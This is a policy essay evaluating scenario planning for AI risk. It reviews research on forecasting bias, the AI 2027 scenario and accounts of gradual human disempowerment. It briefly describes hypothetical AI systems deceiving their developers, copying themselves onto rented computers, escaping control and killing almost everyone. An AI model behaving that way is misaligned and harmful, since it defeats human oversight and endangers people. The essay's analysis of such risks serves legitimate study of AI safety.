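Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested the effect of scenarios on judgement in two experiments. MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins for strategic issues they had chosen themselves, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. He argues that scenario planning uses one bias to offset another. A detailed story makes an unlikely future feel more probable than it is, which makes people less attached to the future they expected.

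A wider range is an improvement only if the original was too narrow. A forecast that market share will be between 0% and 100% is always correct but useless. The experiments also lacked a control group, so the students might have widened their ranges simply because someone asked them twice.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did use a control group and found the opposite. They asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts spanning five decades, on subjects such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who had read none. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest that the results may differ because of the control group or because the MBA students knew their subjects better. Officials thinking about AI in 2035 are probably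 closer to the undergraduates.

The evidence on framing bias is more encouraging. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as a gain or as a loss. For example, people may support a rule that "protects 90% of jobs" and oppose one that "destroys 10% of jobs". *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced their framing bias and had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional planning tools. However, Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated the quality of their own decisions. People who have just put effort into an elaborate exercise have a reason to think well of the result.

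### Experts and thirty-year investments

Phadnis and his co-authors tested whether scenarios affect experienced people making real decisions. They ran three workshops at US transport agencies, which were choosing investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners. They gave their views a few days before the workshop, again after working through one scenario, and again after seeing the results from all the scenarios.

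In the first two workshops, the experts changed many of their answers but did not become more or less confident overall. Experts at a state transport department changed their recommendation or their confidence in it in 55% of 343 judgements. Experts at an ocean port did so in 70% of 285 judgements, but their average confidence only went from 81.1% to 81.4%. Scenarios therefore did not seem to correct overconfidence. The judgements experts were most certain of were the least likely to change, with about 36% changing after one scenario in both workshops.

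In the third workshop, at a federal agency, the experts shifted towards more flexible strategies. They chose the least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, 65% of the time before the exercise and 50% of the time afterwards. Support for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23%. Advocates of scenario planning would hope for such a shift, but the 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people, and the statistical test treated the answers as independent, so it probably overstated how certain the result was. None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed every expert's advice.

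At the port, experts who changed their minds about an investment tended to move towards what suited the scenario they had worked on, which reflects less well on the method. The researchers had assigned experts to scenarios at random within each type of employer, and the question was whether the agency should make the investment, not whether it would pay off in that scenario. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group considered useful in its scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. When the group considered the investment wasteful, they became less favourable 69% of the time, compared with 53% overall.

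Being randomly assigned a scenario is not evidence that it will happen, so the assignment should not affect how someone judges a 30-year investment. Some of the shift in judgement may have come from useful arguments, since experts spent a morning discussing in detail what the investment could do. Even so, an organisation that gives its staff only one scenario risks pushing their advice towards that future.

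### Do organisations make better decisions?

One field study by Phelps and colleagues linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits. But as Phadnis and colleagues note, successful companies may be more likely to have the time and money for scenario planning.

A business simulation avoids that problem because researchers control who uses scenarios and can see what happens next. *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) used a game in which players had to abandon a strategy that had worked. Players who imagined several different futures were better at switching, although the effect depended on how well they had been doing. This is some of the most relevant evidence for governments, which often stick with plans for too long. But the game rewarded change, and a ministry doesn't know whether its policy has stopped working or is just having a bad year. A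 method that encourages people to switch could also make them abandon a good policy.

*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) refers to the "proven advantages" of scenario planning. It cites Schoemaker's 1993 paper and a 2023 review of reviews by Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette, *Types of Scenario Planning and Their Effectiveness*, but gives no finding from either. A review of reviews can show how much has been written and where the studies agree, but it cannot make up for a lack of control groups in the original studies. Schoemaker co-wrote the 2026 article, and in 2004 he had called the evidence for the method's usefulness anecdotal.

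The same article describes a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a new director asked for a 20-year strategy in 2005. A team wrote three scenarios that took account of emerging commercial and foreign space programmes. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and they rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006. The centre later formed partnerships with industry and adopted one of the team's main ideas, that it should link NASA with outside partners. The scenarios may have prepared people for this, but commercial spaceflight was also becoming much harder to dismiss, and one case isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

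Scenario planning can also become a formality. Chermack and colleagues summarise research on the public climate reports of 24 large Australian companies. The research found that many of the companies treated scenario planning as a disclosure exercise, and only some reported a concrete change in investment, business model or risk management. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research evaluating scenarios and noted a shortage of research on their influence. It warned that even well-made scenarios may have no effect on policy if the organisation has no real way to use them.

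### When probabilities add up to 158%

Some of the strongest evidence against scenario planning comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his study of nearly 20 years of experts' predictions, he found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything. Scenario consultants promise to make people more like foxes. According to Bryan Caplan on Econlib (2006), they claim to reduce overconfidence by having clients imagine why they might be wrong. Tetlock tested this technique.

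*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, describes an exercise on whether Canada would break up, held around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. Experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, which added up to 100%, as they should. They then considered a larger set of more detailed outcomes, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility. Their probabilities for these added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' added up to 209%.

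People make this mistake because each detailed outcome brings to mind reasons it could happen, and they judge it mostly by those reasons. They don't automatically take probability away from the other outcomes. Suppose an official gives AI progress until 2030 a 30% chance of stalling, a 50% chance of continuing steadily and a 20% chance of taking off. A colleague then divides take-off into four mutually exclusive stories, and the official gives each one 12%, which seems modest. Take-off now has 48%, and the three outcomes add up to 128%.

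Dividing each estimate by 1.28 brings the total back to 100%, but take-off still ends up with 37.5%, nearly twice the original estimate, although the official has learned nothing new about AI. Stalling has fallen to about 23% because nobody wrote any stories about it. A scenario library with many disasters and few uneventful futures could mislead its readers in the same way.

Tetlock's experts also adjusted their totals back to 100%, and the foxes' forecasts then became about as inaccurate as the hedgehogs'. Foxes can see how almost any story might come true, which normally helps them but here led them to believe too many. Hedgehogs mostly kept their original opinions. This complicates the common advice to fill scenario teams with open-minded people, since their probability estimates may suffer most.

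Too few scenarios can also impair judgement. In an experiment on product demand, people who received a best case and a worst case along with past sales made less accurate forecasts than people who saw only the past sales. Those given the two cases seemed to focus on whichever one matched the latest sales figure and discount the other.

Training can reduce some of these errors. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. The scenario course took about 45 minutes and taught people to generate new futures and use decision trees. It also warned them against incoherent stories and probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes that add up to more than 100%.

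In the first year, trained forecasters did better than untrained ones, but probability training worked best. Among people working alone, the average Brier score in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. This version of the score runs from 0 (best) to 2, and answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The researchers kept only the probability training for the second year.

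Mellers and colleagues provide good evidence that a short course can help, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from imagining futures and how much from the warnings. Their questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and forecasters could check the news and update their answers, which nobody can do for a question about 2040.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

A scenario becomes less likely every time its writer adds a detail that might be wrong. If a story has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the probability of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Readers often find a more detailed story more likely, because the details supply causes and make it easier to picture. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone.

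Experts make this mistake too. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely it was that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although both events together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

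The 33% figure assumes independence, and the steps of a good scenario usually aren't independent. The general formula is P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) and so on, where the bar means "given that". If the first step has an 80% chance, and each later step has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the five-step story has a probability of about 65%. So a critic who multiplies low probabilities without asking whether one event would cause the next can be as wrong as a reader who is carried away by the story.

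The outcome may also be much more likely than any particular story about it. If 20 mutually exclusive stories end with people losing control of AI and each has a 1% chance, the total chance is 20%. Disproving one story would reduce the total only to 19%.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is probably the best-known AI scenario. Its five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster. They describe an American company whose AI systems automate coding and then AI research during 2027. China steals one of the models, and the company finds signs that a later one has been deceiving it. In one ending, the company keeps racing and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and humans keep control, although a very small group holds most of the power.

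*AI 2027* states that it aims for predictive accuracy, unlike the UK government's scenarios. It was also meant to start a debate, and it invited people who disagreed to write alternatives. Many readers took the title to mean that its authors thought superhuman AI would probably arrive by the end of 2027. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still expect superhuman AI to arrive after 2028.

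The forecasts also changed. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 at publication to about 2030 by November 2025. Progress then accelerated in 2026, according to METR's assessment of Anthropic, so his later date does not show that the original story was too fast. Nobody can yet score its main predictions, since 2027 hasn't begun.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario, saying that nobody has a crystal ball but such writing can help people notice important questions. It reached people who would never read a technical forecast, including US vice-president JD Vance, who said in May 2025 that he had read it. Because the scenario was detailed, critics could also dispute specific claims. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objected that it gave AI extraordinary offensive powers while leaving human defences much as they are today. He argued that if AI could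 design a virus to kill everyone by 2030, people would probably also have far better ways to detect and stop one.

A critic writing as "titotal" examined the forecasting model behind the dates. In one version of the model, the length of task that AI can complete doubles repeatedly, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, all the doublings together take less than 50 months (5 ÷ 0.1), however many there are, so changing the assumed starting capability of AI makes little difference to the date. The authors accepted some of the criticisms and later published a new model. Publishing the calculations made this correction possible, but many more people had already read the story than would ever read the calculations.

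The conjunction problem is a reasonable objection to treating the month-by-month story as a prediction. It is a weaker objection to the claim that automated AI research could lead to a rapid loss of control, because that could happen in a different year or without a theft by China. The Phadnis workshops suggest that a policymaker who studies only *AI 2027* may start to favour policies that suit its world, even after agreeing that the story is unlikely to come true in detail.

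### Does it matter if scenarios aren't forecasts?

Scenario planners can reply that they aim to prepare people, not to estimate probabilities. Chermack and colleagues describe the method as a way to manage uncertainty without trying to predict the future. Abdelwahed and colleagues likewise call a scenario plausible if it can happen, even if it is unlikely. However, they describe the evidence that the method counters bias as mixed.

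The reply answers part of Tetlock's criticism. His experts had to give a probability for every outcome, while the UK's Government Office for Science deliberately gives none. A hospital manager doesn't need to estimate the chance of a power cut to find out that the backup generator won't start.

But preparation costs money, and the people who decide how to spend it need some idea of what is likely. Suppose an emergency AI unit would cost £10 million and prevent £100 million of damage if a certain crisis occurred. The unit is worth buying if the chance of that crisis is above 10%. If a vivid workshop raises officials' estimate of that chance from 5% to 15%, they will buy the unit even if nobody mentions a probability, and their error will be harder to see without the numbers.

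Sarma and colleagues make a stronger case for preparation. They argue that planning for difficult scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones, and that planners should not base everything on a comfortable, seemingly probable future. This argument is plausible for general tools such as emergency communications, but weaker for specialised ones, as Britain's influenza drugs showed. Officials would still need to judge which kind they were buying.

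Planners could keep the benefits of scenarios and avoid some of the bias by asking for probabilities before anyone reads a story. They could ask again afterwards, check that the probabilities of exclusive outcomes still add up to 100%, and require a reason for any large change. A good reason would be a fact the reader hadn't known, such as that two companies own most of the computing power, rather than a sense that the story felt real.

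### No controlled trial for AI

No published controlled study appears to have tested whether AI scenario exercises improve judgement. The RAND games, for instance, recorded what players thought but did not compare the players with similar people who had spent the same two hours reading a briefing. Evidence from transport planners and management students is helpful, but AI involves less familiar technology and more frightening stories, both of which could make the biases worse.

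A trial would be fairly easy to run. A government could randomly assign officials to a scenario workshop or to an ordinary briefing with the same facts. Researchers would compare how accurately the two groups forecast events over the next year, and how well they handled a simulated crisis that was new to both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, researchers would need about 64 people in each group. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would require nearly 400 in each, and more if people worked in teams and influenced one another. Departments that already plan to train all their staff could run the trial at little extra cost by drawing lots for who attends first and testing everyone before the second group begins.

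## Why is slow degradation hard to map?

Most AI scenario exercises start with an event, such as a company announcing AGI, a virus escaping, or a model copying itself onto rented computers. Slow degradation is harm that builds up through many small losses, with no such event to start from. For example, people might gradually have less say over their government, their work and the information they receive. Each loss may be too small to plan for, and some look like progress.

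### Two accounts of gradual harm

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if AI never improved suddenly and no AI system tried to seize power. It assumes that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run them. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but much of that influence depends on being needed. For example, a strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with software.

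In the economy, companies that insist on human decision-makers would lose business to competitors that hand decisions to faster, cheaper AI. Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for more than a century, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of spending. If wages disappeared, most people would lose their influence over what the economy produces. Expectations could speed up the shift to AI. Students may not train for a profession they expect AI to take over, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people to hire and more reason to automate.

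Kulveit and colleagues compare cultural ideas and customs to organisms that need human hosts. A belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with it, which has limited the damage such beliefs can do. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep a harmful belief in circulation with far fewer human believers. Their early example is Sydney, a volatile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Conversations with Sydney went viral and entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave the same way. The harm was small, but the pattern survived partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

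States depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. A government with automated forces would also no longer have to worry about soldiers and police officers refusing orders.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and culture can flow in either direction, so a healthy state may not restrain the economy, and a healthy culture may not restrain the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both public policy and public attitudes.

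*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt event that destroys humanity or its prospects. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The paper's main example, Perfect Storm MISTER, is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and blocs led by the US and China run separate technological and financial systems. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

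In a healthier world, engineers might have restored the grid before the damage spread. Kasirzadeh argues that the same shock can be survivable or fatal depending on what has already worn away.

Emergency planners can rehearse for a blackout, but the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe need not include any such event. People might stay rich while losing influence, or might eventually struggle to afford food and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as an accumulation that ends in a critical event, but then describes the risk as having no single defining event. Planners therefore can't tell from this literature whether there is an event to prepare for.

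### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts leave out much of how societies respond to technology. He argues that the feedback in them only makes matters worse, and that the public mostly looks on. Judging by history, people would fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and in 2023 American screenwriters fought for rules on the use of AI.

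Jedlička expects people whose living depends on the AI industry to defend it, and people who have lost work or autonomy to organise against it. Some users will grow attached to AI companions, while others will resent being managed by software and resist it. Responses will also vary by country, since the EU's job protections and social security may absorb some of the shock, while China's government can control both deployment and public debate. He therefore expects many branching paths rather than a single gradual decline. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's response to the AI they expect becomes strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps before that AI exists.

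The critique is partly overstated, since two earlier works partly answer it. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, and in her account of surveillance, citizens resist and governments respond by watching them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits on lobbying and persuasion, which makes resistance harder. A country that gives up the benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence may also fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in the states whose people have the least say.

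Jedlička is right, however, that neither work shows how much resistance would be enough to stop the decline. His own examples don't show this either, since he accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and he offers no procedure for turning his social mechanisms into scenarios. Still, anyone who writes a scenario of slow decline should learn from him to explain who objects and why they lose.

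### No event and no owner

A gradual loss of human influence over public decisions is harder to map than a flood because it has no start date and nobody is assigned to watch for it. After a flood, planners can ask when the warning came, who was on duty and how long the pumps took to arrive. Suppose instead that the justice ministry buys software that drafts judgments, the tax authority automates its audits, and schools let an AI system decide which pupils need help. Each institution acts within its own remit and for good reasons, but none is responsible for assessing the combined effect.

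Institutions therefore tend to study sudden events. In their capability-planning pilot, Mengesha and colleagues preferred scenarios with clear triggers or tangible harms because these make it easier to tell when a crisis starts and where a government could intervene. RAND's games have a similar bias, since players can respond to a crisis in two hours but can't live through 20 years of small concessions. This focus is sensible for improving emergency response, but it becomes a problem if officials treat the resulting scenarios as a full list of what could go wrong.

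The UK Government officially separates acute risks from chronic ones. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The accompanying *Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines acute risks as discrete, time-bound events that require a sudden emergency response, and chronic risks as continuous challenges that erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. The guide lists the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

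The UK Government assesses chronic risks by a separate method, and its *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 of them in seven themes. In an earlier edition of the register, the government said it had left chronic risks out to keep the document usable for people who work in resilience. That is a fair reason, because a fire chief planning for next winter has little use for a chapter on the long-term future of work. But leaving them out also separates slow AI harm from the process that produces stockpiles, response teams and drills.

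The two processes meet at one point, when the government updates the register. The officials responsible for each risk then have to show how chronic risks, including AI, interact with and worsen acute events. They could record, for example, that AI makes cyberattacks faster, or that hospital staff no longer know how to work without their software. The rule would not cover a loss of influence that never made an emergency worse.

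The chronic label doesn't help with sudden AI crises either. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it leaves the UK with only one current route for preparing for acute AI risks, the National Capabilities Assessment, which reviews how well the government could respond to emergencies. They also found no body responsible for working out what departments would need between them. However, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own register of the full range of AI risks, including loss-of-control scenarios. Recording a slow risk there is useful, but somebody still has to persuade a court or a tax office to change how it uses AI.

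### How far ahead do planners look?

Mengesha and colleagues take the two-year limit and 1-in-100,000 minimum for the UK's classified assessment from sources dated 2018 and 2021. The government published different rules in July 2026. Officials now assess the likelihood of non-malicious risks over the next five years, but use two years for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, because those threats change faster. The lowest likelihood band covers anything below 0.2%, and the published description of the method gives no minimum. A 0.2% chance over five years is roughly 1 in 2,500 a year, and much rarer risks still fall within that band. The classified version may apply stricter tests.

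Five years is still short for a harm that takes decades. The likelihood question also suits slow decline poorly. It makes sense to ask how likely a major flood is by 2031. But if human influence is already declining, the chance of some decline by then is 100%, and a minister can't tell from that figure where the decline will end.

AI scenarios have short horizons too. Government Office for Science scenarios run to 2030, about four years ahead, as Aldane notes. Suppose a government had an index of human influence that fell by 3% a year. A four-year scenario would show a loss of 11%, which many officials would consider tolerable. After 20 years the loss would be 46%.

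Writing a new scenario every four years would not solve this if each edition started from the present. Every edition would show the same 11% loss. Five in a row would cover the whole fall to 54, but someone who read only one would not see it.

### An alarm that never sounds

Suppose the same government sets an alarm for any year the index falls by 5% or more. The alarm never sounds, because the index falls by 3% each year.

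| Year | Index | Fall since the previous year | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 94 | 3% | 6% |
| 4 | 89 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 74 | 3% | 26% |
| 20 | 54 | 3% | 46% |

The annual comparison fails because its baseline falls along with the index. If officials compared each reading with the original 100 instead, the same 5% alarm would sound in year two.

Measurement error makes the annual comparison worse. If each reading is typically off by about 2 points, the difference between two readings is typically off by about 2.8 points (2 × √2), almost as much as a year's decline. A sceptical official could reasonably dismiss each year's fall as noise, but would find it much harder to dismiss a fall of 14 points over five years.

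People's sense of what is normal can shift in the same way. Someone who joins a benefits office in year 15 never saw staff decide most claims there, and will compare any further automation with the office as it was last month. Kulveit and colleagues add that we often have no outside reference point for measuring how well a society serves its members. Nobody has lived in an economy or a state that could do without people, so people can easily overlook how much being needed protects them.

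### An end state without the path

Many scenarios describe the world in a certain year but give little detail about how it got there. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, automation eliminates nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs by 2040. Those jobs could disappear steadily, at about 3.3% a year from 2025. Or almost nothing could change until 2036, and the economy could then lose 12% of the remaining jobs in each of the next four years. The 2040 figures would be the same, but the first path would give a government time to retrain people, while the second would require emergency income support almost at once.

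A description of an end state also leaves out when a change became hard to reverse. Jedlička gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks. Every mile of track laid afterwards made the decision more expensive to undo. Something similar could happen if a court service let one company's AI system organise its records. Switching might be cheap in the first year, costly in the fifth and unaffordable by the tenth, when the staff who knew the old system have retired. A minister needs to know when switching will stop being affordable, but a description of the courts in 2040 doesn't include that date.

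Adding a timeline helps, but a 20-year story needs many more steps than a four-year one, so the conjunction fallacy becomes a bigger problem.

### Causes that strengthen one another

Suppose that people's influence over each of the economy, culture and the state would fall by 1% a year if their influence over the other two stayed constant, and that decline in each of the other two adds another percentage point. All three then fall by 3% a year. An economist who studied only the economy, and assumed the rest of society wouldn't change, would expect people's influence over it to be at 82% of its starting level after 20 years, but it would be at 54%. If the government stopped the cultural decline, the other two would still fall by 2% a year and reach 67%. The policy would have helped a great deal, but voters who saw their influence still falling might conclude that it had failed.

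These figures hold only if the links between the three are known and constant, which they aren't. The size of an effect may also change suddenly at a threshold. In Kasirzadeh's account, small disruptions do limited damage for years, until society is fragile enough for another small disruption to bring it down. Investigators would then probably blame the cyberattack, since it came last and had a culprit, and pay less attention to the 15 years before it.

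Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulative risk is too complicated to track. She replies that complexity is an advantage of her model, because recognising the connections lets people design better-targeted monitoring. This reply is only half convincing, because knowing that everything is connected does not tell a regulator which of several hundred connections to watch. She acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how the feedback loops interact or what the early warning signs would be, and she proposes using computer simulations to find out.

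### Gains that arrive with the losses

Changes that reduce human influence often bring benefits people want, so people are less likely to agree on stopping them than on stopping a flood, which does almost nobody any good. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state in which AI has lowered crime and petty corruption and improved public services. The same systems could predict and prevent protests, but citizens would notice the safer streets first. Kulveit and colleagues also mention AI companions, which could offer patience and affection to people who get too little of either from others.

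Economic figures may also be reassuring. Suppose the economy grows by 5% a year while the share of it that people control falls by 3% a year. The amount they control still grows by about 1.9% a year. After 20 years people are 44% richer, but their share is only 54% of what it was, a decline that measures of living standards would not show.

Wages could mislead planners in another way. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include in their paper, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before machines can do everything. A ministry that used wages as its signpost would see them rise for years and get no warning until workers had already lost much of their bargaining power.

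The gains also make countermeasures expensive. A bank will probably obey a rule that people must approve every loan if the rule costs it £1 million a year, but if it costs £1 billion, the bank has a strong reason to hire one person to approve 10,000 loans a day without reading them. Official figures would still show that a person approved every loan.

### Is the change harmful at all?

People may see the same change and disagree about whether anything has been lost. Suppose human judges used to decide all civil cases, and 40% of people could afford to bring one. After the courts automate simple cases, judges decide 80% and AI decides the rest, but 60% of people can now afford to go to court. An index that weights the two percentages equally is 70 both before and after. If judges' decisions count twice as much as access, the index falls from 80 to about 73. A lawyer might prefer the second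 index, while a tenant who has just won back a deposit might prefer the first, and more data would not settle which weights are correct.

One open research question Kulveit and colleagues list is how to tell AI that strengthens people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. They also say that a culture in which AI produces most of the news and entertainment is not obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would find it harder to change course if it later became harmful.

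Culture also shapes what people want. A generation that grows up with AI advisers may be content to let them choose its schools, jobs and politicians. Surveys would show high satisfaction, and an outsider who called this a loss would be judging people by values they no longer held. The outsider might still be right, because people can be content with an arrangement they are unable to leave. But a planner can't assume the outsider is right, and a government that wanted to act would have to persuade people who felt fine.

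### Responses that change the path

The UK's AI scenarios leave out British policy, which is manageable over four years. Over 20 years, it would mean that several elections passed without any government responding to events, which Jedlička would rightly call implausible. But if planners include responses, they have to guess what future governments will do, and the number of possible paths multiplies.

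A response can also move the problem elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution, such as the negative income tax favoured by Google DeepMind's researchers, could weaken people politically. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and cooperative, but it gains leverage over them if they depend on its payments instead. Someone who judged the policy only by its effect on poverty would record a success and might not notice that voters had become easier to threaten. This risk doesn't justify leaving people in poverty, but it is a reason to look at more than income. The same problem arises if a state protects its citizens from manipulative AI by deciding what they may read.

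Forecasts can also change the path. Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A warning about AI could instead prevent what it predicts. Suppose researchers warn in 2030 that courts are losing control of their own decisions, Parliament passes a law to keep judges in charge, and by 2040 the courts are working well. Critics could then say the warning was mistaken. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, so researchers learn much less from their record than weather forecasters, whose forecasts don't change the weather.

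### Does slow change leave time to correct it?

Despite these difficulties, a slow problem may still be preferable to a fast one. A government has hours to respond when a model escapes, but may have decades when the problem is a gradual loss of influence. In that time it can run trials, learn from other countries and reverse mistakes. Jedlička notes that societies have often avoided technological traps by correcting themselves, and a history of AI that included every strike, lawsuit and election might look much less alarming than either gradual account.

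The invented index supports this view up to a point. Suppose people can reverse the decline while the index is above 60. At 3% a year, it falls below 60 in year 17. A government that heeded the fixed-baseline alarm in year two would have about 15 years to act, while one that relied on the annual alarm would have the same time but not know that it needed to act.

Having more time also helps less if the means of correction weaken. Residents can still vote, sue and protest at full strength ten years after a factory pollutes their river, but in the accounts by Kulveit and Kasirzadeh, these powers are among the things that weaken. Kulveit and colleagues note that even very harmful regimes have so far depended on people to run them, which limited how long they could neglect basic human needs. A state that no longer needed people would lack that limit, so past recoveries are weaker evidence than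 they seem. Jedlička concedes a similar point when he warns against survivorship bias, since only societies that escaped their traps are still here to feel confident about escaping.

Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local problem can disrupt economies everywhere. But the same connections let countries share vaccines and data during the pandemic, so interdependence could speed up recovery as well as collapse.

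"Gradual" may not mean slow. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. Many people would consider his estimate far too high. Still, if the process took ten years, it could be over within two or three parliamentary terms, and a law that took four years to pass and three to enforce would use up most of that time.

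Climate change is probably the best test of whether slow problems are easier to handle, and Kasirzadeh uses it as a comparison for accumulative risk. Scientists identified the warming decades ago, measured it against a fixed baseline and published scenarios that ran to 2100. Governments had the time and the information to act, but they acted slowly because fossil fuels brought large benefits, the costs of change fell on powerful industries, and each country had reason to wait for the others.

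## What would make slow degradation visible to planners?

Climate scientists could track global warming by measuring temperature in degrees against a fixed baseline. There is no agreed unit or baseline for people's influence over institutions that use AI. Planners can still make a gradual loss of influence easier to notice by recording dates, decisions and measurements before staff and citizens get used to each change.

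### Scenarios written as dated paths

A path scenario follows a situation year by year instead of describing only how it ends. Climate researchers do this with emissions up to 2100, and *AI 2027* did it month by month. For a slow harm, the writer should also record what officials would see at each step and what it would cost to go back. Here is a path for an invented benefits office:

| Year | What changes | What officials see | Cost of going back |
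|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Software drafts each decision and a caseworker approves it | Waiting times fall from eight weeks to two | £2 million |
| 2032 | Caseworkers see only the claims the software flags, and the office stops hiring | Staff costs fall by half | £15 million |
| 2037 | The last caseworkers who can assess a claim unaided retire | The measured error rate stays at 3% | £90 million and three years of training |
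| 2043 | The same software decides appeals | Appeals fall by 70% | No other system can do the work |

Officials see nothing alarming in any of these years. The only warning is the rising cost of going back.

The UK Government's Chronic Risks Analysis recommends a simple version of this exercise. Users pick several long-term risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios in which those risks combine. They keep the most challenging scenario and work out its consequences a year ahead, then at two to three years, three to five, and five to 20. The last band is too wide for the benefits office, because a team working in 2028 would have to group 2037, when the change can still be reversed with difficulty, with 2043, when it can't be reversed.

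Paths can also make decline look smoother than it would be. Jedlička contrasts accounts that extend general trends with those that allow for unique events, such as a catastrophe that permanently changes a society's course. Planners could write a second path in which a scandal in 2034 leads the office to rehire its caseworkers, then ask what made the difference. They should also give ranges for the dates, since readers may mistake a path with exact years for a forecast.

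### Working backwards from a bad ending

Backcasting, which the Canadian researcher John Robinson named in 1982 in work on energy policy, can start from a degraded future as well as a desirable one. When it starts from a degraded future, it works more like Gary Klein's "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and each member writes down why.

A team could start with the benefits office in 2043 and work backward, asking at each step what had to be true just before. The software took over appeals because no trained staff were left to hear them, and none were left because the office had stopped hiring in 2032. It stopped hiring because the business case included the salaries saved but not the cost of losing the ability to check the software. The decision that mattered was made in an ordinary finance document, which no emergency planner would have read. A rule that every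 such document must estimate the cost of returning to manual work might have changed that decision.

Working backwards also helps planners decide where to intervene. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* traces a chain from capable AI to its widespread use, then to lost jobs and people who can't afford basic needs. It argues that governments can do little at the start of the chain because people want the benefits of capable AI, so most intervention has to come later, in how society adopts AI and supports those who lose out.

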